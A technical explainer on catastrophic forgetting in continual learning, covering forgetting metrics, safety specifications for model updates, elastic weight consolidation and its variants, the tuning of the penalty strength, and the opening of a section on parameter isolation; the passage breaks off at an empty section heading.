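# Weight penalties and parameter isolation in continual learning: what they preserve and what they cannot guarantee

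## Updating a trained network: forgetting, specifications and certificates

Continual learning is the training of one model on a sequence of tasks, usually without full access to the data from earlier tasks. Its central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on a later task often loses, quickly and almost completely, its ability to perform earlier ones. Two families of methods reduce this loss without keeping the old data. Weight penalties discourage changes to the parts of the network that mattered for earlier tasks, and parameter isolation reserves separate parts for each task. How much they preserve depends heavily on the test. Even a good benchmark score does not show whether an updated model still meets a requirement that it met before, which the person responsible for a deployed model has to know.

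### Why new training overwrites old behaviour

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Training computes the gradient of the loss, the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this thousands of times, usually on small batches of examples.

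Let θ be the full list of weights. Suppose a network has been trained on an old task, and its operator continues training it on data from a new task alone. Each step now lowers the loss on the new task but leaves out the loss on the old one, so nothing keeps θ near the values that worked for the old task. Because the same weights produce the outputs for both tasks, a change that improves performance on the new task will often worsen it on the old one.

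Researchers knew early on that some interference of this kind would occur, but they expected it to be mild. Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) tested a small network by teaching it the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, then training it on the 17 that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five training trials on the new ones. Five trials later the figure was 1%, and by trial 15 the network got none of the old sums right. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material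 in models of human memory, which was a particular problem for those models because people forget gradually.

The same network can learn both tasks if the trainer interleaves their examples, as van de Ven and colleagues point out, so a lack of capacity does not cause the forgetting. The cause is the path that training takes through the space of possible weights. French describes this space as having "weight cliffs", where even a small move wrecks earlier learning. He also reports that a network that fails every old question can sometimes relearn the old answers very quickly, so part of the earlier learning must survive in the weights. This matters for theories of memory but is little help to an operator, whose model gives wrong answers in the meantime.

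Much larger networks still forget. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) reports experiments on language models trained on one domain of text after another. The model with 410 million weights forgot 0.164 nats per token, and the one with 1 billion weights forgot 0.399 (a nat is a unit of prediction loss, and a token is a short piece of text). In both models, at least 97% of the forgetting was avoidable in principle. The larger model forgot more, but both used the same training recipe without retuning, so the difference may be due as much to the recipe as to size.

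The obvious way to prevent forgetting is to train on old and new data together. According to van de Ven and colleagues, practitioners in industry tend to go further and periodically retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data, despite the cost. Continual learning is for cases where retraining is too expensive or the old data are no longer available.

### Three ways to set the test

Whether a network has "forgotten" depends on what the test requires it to do. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three settings, and a standard toy problem called split MNIST shows how they differ. It divides MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on through 8 and 9). The network learns the tasks in order and is then tested on images from all five.

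In task-incremental learning, the tester names the task along with the image. In domain-incremental learning, the tester does not name the task, but all tasks have the same possible outputs, here "even" and "odd", so the network can answer without identifying the task. In class-incremental learning, the tester does not name the task and the network must tell all the classes apart. The table follows one image, a handwritten 2, through the three settings. It also gives average accuracies from *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) for a network with no protection against forgetting and for one trained on all the digits at once.

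| Setting | Question about the image of a 2 | Trained in sequence, no protection | Trained on all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | This comes from the 2-or-3 task. Which is it? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is this digit even or odd? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

The unprotected network's low scores are almost exactly what a network that could classify only the last pair of digits would get. In the class-incremental setting, a network that classified the last pair perfectly and got the other eight digits wrong every time would score about 20%. In the domain-incremental setting, a network that classified the last pair perfectly and guessed on the rest would score about 60%.

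Class-incremental learning is also hard because the network must distinguish between classes it never saw together. To recognise a 2, it must tell it apart from a 3, which it saw in the same task, and from a 0 and a 7, which it saw only in other tasks. Remembering each task perfectly would not be enough. In task-incremental learning, the operator always knows the task at test time, so they can keep a separate network for each task and avoid forgetting entirely. A high task-incremental score is therefore less impressive than it looks, and van de Ven and colleagues argue that separate small networks are the proper baseline.

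The application determines which setting a deployed system falls under. van de Ven and colleagues give learning to drive in different weather conditions as an example of domain-incremental learning. The car must do the same job in snow as in sunshine, and its camera images are not labelled with the weather. Learning is class-incremental when a diagnostic model gains new diseases over time and must distinguish them from those it learned earlier.

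### Measuring what was lost

The usual summary figure is average accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, define it by testing the model on every task after it finishes each one. If $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and there are $T$ tasks, then average accuracy is the mean of the final row:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}$$

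This number can hide a great deal. A model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one that scores 100% and 0%, though the former has forgotten everything and the latter has learned nothing new. So researchers also report how far each old task has moved. In terms of loss, which is the definition that matters most for what follows, forgetting on an old task is its loss now minus its loss just after the network learned it:

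$$E_{\text{old}}(\theta) = L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ denotes the weights at the end of training on the old task. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023) use this form in *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning* and note that it can be negative when training on the new task improves performance on the old one.

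Lopez-Paz and Ranzato call the accuracy version backward transfer. It has the opposite sign because it is current accuracy minus accuracy just after learning, averaged over the old tasks. In one of their experiments, an unprotected network learned 20 tasks of rotated digits. Training with five passes over each task's data instead of one increased forgetting, lowering backward transfer from −0.08 to −0.40 and average accuracy from 0.53 to 0.43.

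Forgetting scores from different papers are not always comparable, because papers measure forgetting from different reference points. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) compares current accuracy with the best the model ever reached on the task. In the paper's example, accuracy on the first of four tasks runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 as training proceeds. Forgetting is 0.3 if measured from the peak, but 0.2 if measured from the accuracy when the model first learned the task. The paper also measures intransigence, the shortfall on a new task compared with a model trained on all the data together. A method that fails to learn new tasks can show zero forgetting, so a forgetting score is of little use on its own.

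The amount of forgetting measured may also differ depending on whether the loss covers the training examples, a separate test set or the full range of cases that the task could present. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) uses the full range. It defines forgetting as the expected increase in population risk, which is the average loss over the old task's whole distribution of examples. An operator also cares about this quantity but can only estimate it from a sample.

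### Four families of remedy

A weight penalty adds a term to the new task's loss that grows as the weights move away from their old values. The term usually grows faster for weights that appear important to the old task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known example. Parameter isolation gives each task its own weights, often listed in a mask, and freezes them after training on that task. Replay mixes stored or generated old examples into the new training data.

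Output matching lets the weights change but penalises changes in the network's outputs. In Li and Hoiem's (2016) version, *Learning without Forgetting*, the trainer records the old network's responses to the new task's images, then trains the network to reproduce those responses while it learns the new labels. This requires no old data, but its weakness, which Li and Hoiem acknowledge, is that the new task's images may be a poor sample of the old task's inputs.

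### What it means to meet a specification

Forgetting is a difference, while a safety requirement is normally a level. A model that drops from 99% to 97% accuracy has forgotten more than one that drops from 95.5% to 94.5%, yet if the requirement is 95%, only the latter is in breach. To state requirements of this kind, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, use a function φ that scores the model's behaviour on an example, with lower scores better, and a threshold δ. The model meets the specification if

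$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\varphi(\theta, x, y)\big] \le \delta$$

where $P$ is the distribution of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ in the old task, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then δ = 0.05 means an expected error rate of at most 5%. A certificate is a proof, under stated assumptions, that a model or every model in some set meets the specification.

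The usefulness of the definition depends on the choice of φ and $P$. The average error rate over all patients can stay below 5% while the rate for a small group rises to 30%, so an operator who cares about that group needs a separate specification for it. A certificate for $P$ also gives no assurance once real inputs drift away from $P$.

With this in hand, it is possible to separate three claims that discussions of forgetting tend to run together.

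The weakest claim is that a method reduced forgetting in tests. Such a claim compares methods on particular networks and data. Lanzillotta and colleagues observe that it does not guarantee equally low forgetting elsewhere. It also includes no threshold.

A more useful claim is that a particular updated model meets the specification. This claim concerns a single setting of the weights, however they were reached. An operator can support it, within a margin of statistical error, by testing the model on fresh examples of the old task, but the evidence applies only until the next update.

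The most demanding claim is that every update the method could produce will meet the specification. Let $M$ be the update procedure, which takes the current weights and a new dataset $D'$ and returns a change to the weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call the procedure δ-safe if

$$\text{for every } D':\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\varphi(\theta + M(\theta, D'), x, y)\big] \le \delta$$

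The definition requires performance on the old task to stay within the threshold for every new dataset $D'$, even one that is mislabelled or chosen by an adversary. Since $D'$ may also be empty, the original model must already meet the specification. The definition does not require any success on the new task, so a procedure that never changes the weights satisfies it trivially. The practical problem is to leave the weights enough freedom to learn something, for instance by confining them to a region in which every setting meets the specification (a locally invariant domain).

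Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues hold that penalties, isolation and replay reduce forgetting without formal guarantees. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a paper on safe updates in reinforcement learning, says the same of penalties. The claim seems too broad for isolation, because a separate network for each named task cannot forget. Theorists have also begun to derive bounds on forgetting for ordinary training. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) presents what it describes as the first closed-form forgetting guarantees for neural networks trained by gradient descent. But such results depend on particular assumptions about the network and the tasks, and an operator would have to show that their system meets them.

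### Which claim a deployed system needs

A manufacturer may approve a pedestrian detector for clear weather and later want to train it on snow. Evidence that the training method reduced forgetting on digit images is a reason to try it, but little more. Before release, the manufacturer needs to know that this updated detector still meets the clear-weather specification. The same applies to a diagnostic model that a hospital extends to a new group of patients. If someone tests every version before use, a verdict on each finished model is enough.

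It is no longer enough when nobody reviews an update before it is used, as with a device that keeps learning from its own recordings, or when a regulator approves a plan for future updates in advance. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, US Food and Drug Administration guidelines permit such pre-planned updates only if the developer can demonstrate beforehand that they are safe. The developer must therefore show that the safety claim holds for every update the plan allows.

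Re-testing also requires data from the old task. Li and Hoiem note that old data may be "unrecorded, proprietary, or simply too cumbersome" to use, and van de Ven and Tolias add privacy concerns and limits on memory. These obstacles hinder retraining more than testing, because a test set can be far smaller than the training set. An organisation that must delete millions of patient records may still be able to keep a few thousand with consent. If it can keep none, it must complete any proofs about the old task before it deletes the data.

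## Penalizing changes to important weights

When training on the old task ends, the operator records each weight's value and uses the old data to estimate the weight's importance to the task. The operator can then delete the data, because the penalty uses only these two numbers per weight in later training. How well the model retains the old task depends on how well the numbers summarise the data and how strongly the operator penalises changes to the weights.

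### The procedure in order

1. Train the network on the old task until the loss stops falling.
2. While the old data are still available, estimate the importance $F_i$ of each weight $i$, meaning how much the old task would suffer if that weight changed.
3. Store the final weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and the importances.
4. Train on the new task, minimising the new loss plus a penalty.
5. Before starting a further task, estimate importances on the data just used, add them to the stored ones, and store the current weights in place of the earlier ones.

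The penalised loss in step 4 is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{old},i})^2$$

The second term is the surrogate loss, a quadratic that replaces the old task's true loss, and λ sets how much it counts relative to the new task's loss. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) and compared its penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value. The spring pulls with a force of $\lambda F_i$ times the distance the weight has moved. An unimportant weight therefore moves almost freely, while an important one moves only if that greatly reduces the new task's loss.

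With this penalty, a network can learn a new task only if some good solution to it lies near the old solution. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that this is likely in large networks, where many different weight settings perform equally well. They also measured how much the important weights of two tasks overlap, to check whether EWC uses separate parts of the network for each task. Two very similar tasks relied on the same weights throughout the network, while two dissimilar tasks relied on different weights in the early layers but shared those near the output.

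### Where the EWC penalty comes from

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty by treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Call the old task A and the new task B, with training data $D_A$ and $D_B$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}$$

The term $\log p(D_B \mid \theta)$ is the new task's loss with the sign reversed, if the loss is the negative log probability of the correct answers, as is usual for classifiers. The posterior, $p(\theta \mid D_A)$, assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and contains everything the old data can contribute. If we could store the exact posterior, we would lose nothing by training on the tasks in sequence. No one can store it for a large network, so EWC approximates it in several steps to derive its penalty.

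The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on the weights that training found. At those weights, $\theta_A$, the posterior is at a peak, so its gradient is zero and the leading term in its expansion is quadratic:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_A)^\top H\,(\theta - \theta_A) + \text{constant}$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves upward in each direction. The approximation is good near $\theta_A$ but may be poor further away.

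Second derivatives are expensive to compute, so EWC uses the Fisher information instead. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out this step: if the network predicts the old data almost perfectly, $H$ is approximately $N_A F$, where $N_A$ is the number of old examples and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The entry of $F$ for a single weight is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

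In words, the importance of weight $i$ depends on how strongly a small change in it would alter the log probability of each possible answer $y$ to an old input $x$. These effects are squared and then averaged over inputs and answers, with each answer weighted by the probability the network assigns it. The squaring has to come first because, at the end of training, the gradients of individual examples still point in various directions but their average is close to zero, so squaring the average would make every weight look unimportant.

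The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one entry per weight, and drops the terms that describe how changes in two weights combine. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, computed the full matrix for a small diffusion model, a type of image generator. Keeping only the diagonal gave a relative error close to 1, which is the error a matrix of zeros would have.

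The last change is to the overall scale. Huszár writes that Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced the sample size $N_A$ in the derivation with an adjustable λ to gain more control over the approximation. Training usually minimises the average loss per example rather than the sum. Dividing the whole expression by the number of new examples, $N_B$, to match gives a theoretical value of $\lambda = N_A/N_B$, or 1 for tasks of equal size. In practice the best values are often far from 1, which suggests that λ also compensates for errors from the earlier steps.

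### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, with these losses:

$$L_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(10a^2 + 0.1b^2), \qquad L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big((a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2\big)$$

Training on the old task ends at $a = b = 0$, where the old loss is zero. The old task is a hundred times as sensitive to $a$ as to $b$, with importances of 10 and 0.1. The new task's loss is lowest when both weights are 1. The table compares training without a penalty, EWC with λ = 1, and a uniform penalty. The uniform penalty's strength (about 1.83) is chosen to give the same loss on the new task as EWC.

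| Training on the new task | $a$ | $b$ | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.417 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.633 | 0.417 |

EWC holds $a$ near its old value and lets $b$ move most of the way to 1. The uniform penalty moves both weights equally and, for the same performance on the new task, ends with almost eight times as much loss on the old one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a network on several versions of MNIST, each with its pixels shuffled differently. A uniform penalty reduced forgetting but restricted the weights too much for the network to learn the next version properly. With EWC, the network learned the new version and retained the old.

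The example is favorable to EWC because it meets three conditions that real networks do not: the old loss is exactly quadratic, the two weights do not interact, and the importances are exactly right. Under these conditions, the surrogate loss equals the true old loss, so EWC finds the same weights as training on both tasks together.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC's estimates of weight importance by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned an Atari game. Noise concentrated on the weights rated unimportant did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were informative. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher information, did as much damage as noise that merely favoured the unimportant weights. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights do not matter.

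### Three or more tasks

Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest that, when training on a third task, EWC can use two separate penalties to keep the weights close to those learned for each earlier task. Huszár shows that this counts the first task twice. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ on task A and $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ on task B. Training on A ends at 0, and then training on B with λ = 1 ends at ½, the best compromise between the two. A penalty for a third task should therefore be centred on ½. Separate penalties centred on 0 for A and ½ for B balance at ¼, which is too close to A's optimum because the ½ already takes A into account.

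Huszár's correction is to keep a single penalty, centred on the most recent weights, and to add up the importances of all the tasks so far:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \Big(\sum_{t<T} \lambda_t F_{t,i}\Big)(\theta_i - \theta_{T-1,i})^2$$

Here $T$ is the current task and $\theta_{T-1}$ the weights at the end of the previous task. Merging the penalties this way, as in step 5 of the procedure, keeps storage at two numbers per weight, however many tasks the network learns. Huszár notes that raising λ for later tasks can partly offset the bias of separate penalties, so experimenters who tune λ may not notice the bias. The argument for merging is exact only where the quadratic approximation is exact. Where the approximation is poor, only experiments can show whether merged or separate penalties preserve more.

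### Two other measures of importance

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, estimate importance during training instead of afterwards. Their method, Synaptic Intelligence (SI), credits each weight with its share of the fall in loss. A small training step changes the loss by approximately the sum, over all weights, of the gradient times the change in the weight. Adding up these products for weight $k$ along the whole path of training, and reversing the sign so that a fall counts as positive, gives its contribution:

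$$\omega_k = -\int g_k(t)\,\theta_k'(t)\,dt$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient for weight $k$ and $\theta_k'$ is the rate at which the weight changes. SI then divides by the square of the distance $\Delta_k$ that the weight moved during the task, and sums over tasks:

$$\Omega_k = \sum_{\text{tasks}} \frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2 + \xi}, \qquad \text{penalty} = c\sum_k \Omega_k(\theta_k - \theta_{\text{old},k})^2$$

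The small constant ξ keeps the fraction finite when a weight has barely moved, and $c$ scales the penalty, as λ does. Dividing by the squared distance makes the surrogate loss drop by as much as the true loss did over the same distance. Suppose training on the old task in the two-weight example began at $a = 2$. Moving $a$ to 0 lowered the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10\cdot 2^2 = 20$, and the squared distance is 4. Ignoring ξ, the importance is $20/4 = 5$, so with $c = 1$ the penalty on $a$ is $5a^2$, which equals its share of the old loss.

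SI needs no separate pass over the data at the end of a task, but its estimates depend on the path that training took. Zenke and colleagues note that the randomness of small batches usually inflates the estimates, so $c$ normally has to be below 1. A larger problem arises when a weight starts at a good value. If $a$ had begun at 0, it would have contributed nothing to the fall in loss, and its importance would be zero. Training on the new task would then move it all the way to 1 and raise the old loss to about 5. *Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) points out that this matters in practice because most computer vision systems start from a network already trained on other data.

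On later tasks, the importance that SI records partly reflects the protection already in place. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), which still uses SI, notes that its version multiplies the gradient of the loss on the data by the actual change in the weight. That change also depends on the penalty and any limit on the size of training steps.

Aljundi and colleagues drop the loss altogether. Their method, Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), measures how much the network's output $f$ changes when a weight changes, averaged over $N$ inputs:

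$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\lVert\frac{\partial f(x_n;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right\rVert$$

In practice, MAS uses the gradient of the squared length of the network's output vector, which requires one gradient calculation per input instead of a separate one for each output. The penalty has the same form as EWC's.

Because MAS needs no labels, an operator can compute the importances from inputs collected after deployment. Aljundi and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera that always records the same kind of scene. MAS would protect the weights the network needs for that scene and leave others free to change for new tasks. This dependence on the sample is a risk when the specification covers rare cases. A weight that matters only for a small group of patients will receive little protection if the sample includes few of them, and the operator has to correct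 for that when choosing the inputs.

The three methods are more similar than their formulas look. *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2022) presents theoretical and empirical evidence for a common account of them.

### Five ways to compute the Fisher information

Even two implementations of EWC may use different importances, because Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not say exactly how they computed the Fisher information and programmers have since computed it in different ways. Van de Ven (2025) compared five versions in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, running each 30 times with different random seeds. The main test was the task-incremental version of Split CIFAR-10, which divides small photographs of ten kinds of object into five tasks of two classes each. The table gives each version's average accuracy at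 its best value of λ.

| Version | Gradients that it squares | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every possible class for every old example, weighted by its predicted probability | 84.91% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | The same, for 500 randomly chosen examples | 84.57% | 668 s |
| Sampled | One class per example, drawn at random from the network's predictions | 83.77% | 817 s |
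| Empirical | The correct class of each example | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Batched | The combined gradient of 128 examples, using their correct classes | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No penalty | None | 69.53% | 627 s |

Every version beat training without a penalty by about 14 percentage points or more, and the differences among the versions were much smaller. Van de Ven describes the exact version's advantage as significant, but each average has a standard error of about 0.65 points or more. If the runs are independent, the 1.5-point gap between the exact and batched versions is less than twice its standard error. Using 500 examples worked almost as well as using the whole training set and took two-thirds of the time, which may be the more practical finding. Van de Ven recommends saving computation this way instead of using a cruder formula.

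On split MNIST, all the versions reached about 99% accuracy at their best settings, but the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, probably because gradients cancel when they are averaged before squaring. If two examples have gradients of +3 and −3 for some weight, the average of their squares is 9, but the square of their average is 0. Averaging 128 unrelated gradients before squaring would shrink the result by a factor of about 128, so λ has to be larger to compensate.

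According to van de Ven, the batched version is probably the most common in the literature because two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use it. A λ copied from one paper into a different implementation may therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, and van de Ven advises against doing this.

### Examples that the network has learned too well

EWC measures importance by gradients, but a network that is very confident of the right answer has almost no gradient. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace much of EWC's poor performance to this. They analyze the final layer, which computes a raw score, or logit, for each class that the softmax function then turns into a probability. In the empirical version of the Fisher information, the importance of the weights for class $k$ contains the factor $(p_k - y_k)^2$, where $p_k$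 is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The factor for the correct class is 0.01 if the network gives that class a probability of 90%, and 0.0001 if it gives 99%, so the less certain example counts a hundred times as much, other things being equal.

The exact version has the same weakness in a milder form. Averaging over the network's own predictions turns the factor into $p_k(1-p_k)$, which is 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%, a ratio of about nine to one. The curvature measurement is correct, since the loss really is flat around a confident prediction. But later training may move the weights far outside the flat region, and the curvature at the starting point does not show how the loss behaves there.

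Liu and Chang's remedy, logit reversal, flips the sign of every logit when computing the importances and leaves the rest of EWC unchanged. The correct class, which had the highest logit, now has the lowest, so its probability is near 0 instead of 1 and the factor $(p_k - y_k)^2$ is near 1. They also criticise MAS for what they call redundant protection. MAS responds to the size of a logit regardless of its sign, so it protects weights that produce a strongly negative score for a wrong class, even though moderate changes in that score would hardly affect the prediction.

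To illustrate both problems, they report the average importance of the final-layer weights for images of a single class from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the correct class's share of the total.

| Method | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 (correct) | Class 3 | Class 4 | Correct class's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.219 | 0.136 | 0.018 | 56% |
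| MAS | 14.44 | 8.53 | 25.48 | 10.26 | 18.08 | 33% |
| Logit reversal | 5.30 | 6.55 | 41.38 | 2.51 | 11.12 | 62% |

EWC's importances are tiny, as Liu and Chang say, but their distribution over the classes is not very different from that of logit reversal. On this measure, much of the difference is in scale. A larger λ could make up for that, but it cannot correct the imbalance between confident and uncertain examples, and these averages do not show how large that imbalance is.

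Logit reversal can also reproduce the fault that Liu and Chang find in MAS. If three classes have logits of 5, 0 and −5 and the first is correct, then after reversal the correct class has a factor of almost exactly 1, but the class with a logit of −5 has a reversed probability of 0.993 and a factor of 0.99. The penalty therefore protects the weights behind the least likely class nearly as much as those behind the correct one. Liu and Chang acknowledge that a single class can dominate like this but consider it rare. The Bayesian derivation also doesn't support the new importances, because the reversed probabilities are not the network's predictions.

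Logit reversal nevertheless did much better than EWC in tests. In a class-incremental test on CIFAR-100, where the model learned 50 classes first and the rest in five groups of ten, final accuracy was 14.6% with EWC and 50.2% with logit reversal. Liu and Chang also trained a vision-language model on four tasks in turn. Accuracy on the second task, judging whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true, fell from 72.9% to 52.1% with EWC and from 72.8% to 66.5% with logit reversal.

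### What EWC constrains

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, published in November, arrives at the EWC penalty without any Bayesian argument. The starting point is a requirement: train on the new task, but keep the loss on every old example exactly as it was. If $\ell_n(\theta)$ is the loss on old example $n$, the problem is

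$$\min_\theta\, L_{\text{new}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_n(\theta) = \ell_n(\theta_{\text{old}}) \ \text{ for every } n$$

This would be a strong guarantee for the old examples, though stricter than most specifications need, since it forbids improvement as well as decline. But EWC does not solve this problem. Wiest relaxes the problem in stages into one that a trainer can solve without the old data.

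The requirement first becomes a penalty on the squared change in each old example's loss, so the new task can now buy a violation if it gains enough. A linear estimate then replaces the true change in loss. If $g_n$ is the gradient of the loss on example $n$ at the old weights and $\delta$ is the change in the weights, the estimate is $g_n^\top\delta$. Squaring it and averaging over $N$ old examples gives

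$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\delta^\top\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n g_n g_n^\top\Big)\delta$$

For a classifier with the usual loss, the matrix in brackets is the empirical Fisher information. Keeping only its diagonal gives the common form of EWC.

EWC therefore penalizes a surrogate, an approximation of the old loss, rather than constraining the old loss itself. Wiest states that the construction is exact for the squared linear estimate, "not for the original nonlinear equality constraint". In the two-weight example, the surrogate equals the true old loss, but EWC still lets that loss rise from 0 to 0.083 because a penalty discourages forgetting without limiting it. In a real network, the surrogate is only approximate, and Wiest notes that importances fixed at the old weights cannot follow changes in the network's sensitivities as training moves away from those weights.

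The derivation does explain the problem with confident examples more generally. For any type of loss, EWC weights each old example by the squared size of its loss gradient with respect to the network's outputs. Wiest's improved version, IEWC, divides each example's contribution by that quantity, plus a small constant to avoid division by zero, so that well-learned examples count about as much as the rest.

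The change also reduces the influence of bad data. A mislabelled example usually has a large gradient, because the network keeps predicting the true class. When Wiest trained a small two-class network with 5% of the labels flipped, the mislabelled examples accounted for 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher information and 5% under IEWC. If the data contains labelling errors, ordinary EWC may therefore mostly protect weights that were rated important because of the mislabelled examples.

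The effect on accuracy was smaller. On ImageNet-R, a set of images in 200 classes learned twenty at a time, IEWC reached 66.2% and EWC 64.2%, a difference of 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). The two methods did not clearly differ on a sequence of language tasks. Wiest also tested logit reversal in a separate comparison, using the best settings found for each method. It improved an image segmentation score from 0.09 to 0.31, made no difference on language tasks, and lowered ImageNet-R accuracy from 59.8% to 56.9%. The large gains that Liu and Chang report do not seem to carry over to every task and network.

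### Choosing λ

If λ is too small, the network learns the new task well but forgets the old one, and if λ is too large, it retains the old one but fails to learn the new one. In the two-weight example, λ = 0.01 gives a new loss of 0.004 and an old loss of 4.18, while λ = 100 gives a new loss of 0.91 and an old loss of 0.0004. A very large λ can also make training unstable. With λ = 100 and a step size of 0.01, each step of plain gradient descent overshoots, and the error in $a$ grows ninefold.

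Without old data, an operator can tell when λ is too large, because accuracy on the new task is poor or training diverges, but not when it is too small, because everything they can measure looks good.

Researchers usually search for the right value of λ, because it depends on the task, the network, the form of the loss and the formula for importance, and theory and earlier work offer little guidance. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for Atari games. Liu and Chang tried values from 1,000 to 50,000 for their own method on CIFAR-100 and got the best results between 10,000 and 20,000. In Wiest's comparison across five kinds of task, the best value for ordinary EWC ranged from 0.11 for image segmentation to 900,000 for a diffusion model.

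The search for λ normally uses data that the setting is supposed to lack. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, and van de Ven and Tolias, chose λ by trying a range of values. Van de Ven reports results for the λ with the best final accuracy averaged over all five tasks, which can't be calculated without examples of the earlier tasks. Wiest is more careful, choosing λ on validation data from a short list fixed in advance and consulting the test data only afterwards. This keeps the choice from inflating the final score, but comparing the candidates still requires validation examples from every task in the sequence. On ImageNet-R, both EWC and IEWC did best with the largest λ on the list, so a still larger value might have improved either result.

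Published accuracies for penalty methods therefore tend to show what the methods achieve when λ can be adjusted after checking accuracy on the old task. An operator who can keep a small sample of old data can tune λ the same way, but should measure the final accuracy on a second sample. The λ that scores best on the first sample probably did so partly by chance, so its score there will be slightly too high.

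An operator with no old data could try the update on other tasks and reuse the λ that worked best, though the spread in Wiest's values suggests that this λ may transfer badly. Huszár proposes a way to monitor old tasks without their data. The stored penalty for each task approximates the loss on that task, so its current value gives a rough idea of how performance there is changing. But the penalty uses the same importances as training, so it cannot reveal a mistake in them. In the SI example where $a$ began at its ideal value and received no importance, the surrogate loss after training on the new task, with $c = 1$, is about 0.04, while the true old loss is 5.04.

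## Reserving parameters for each task

With a weight penalty, the operator has to choose λ without seeing how much performance on the old task drops. Parameter isolation avoids this problem by freezing the weights that each task relies on after training on it, so that later training changes only the others. Lanzillotta and colleagues write freezing as a mask on the gradient, 0 for frozen weights and 1 for the rest, so frozen weights don't change whatever the new data are. The operator still has to decide how much of the network to reserve for each task and how far later tasks may use what was learned on earlier ones.

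### A new column for each task

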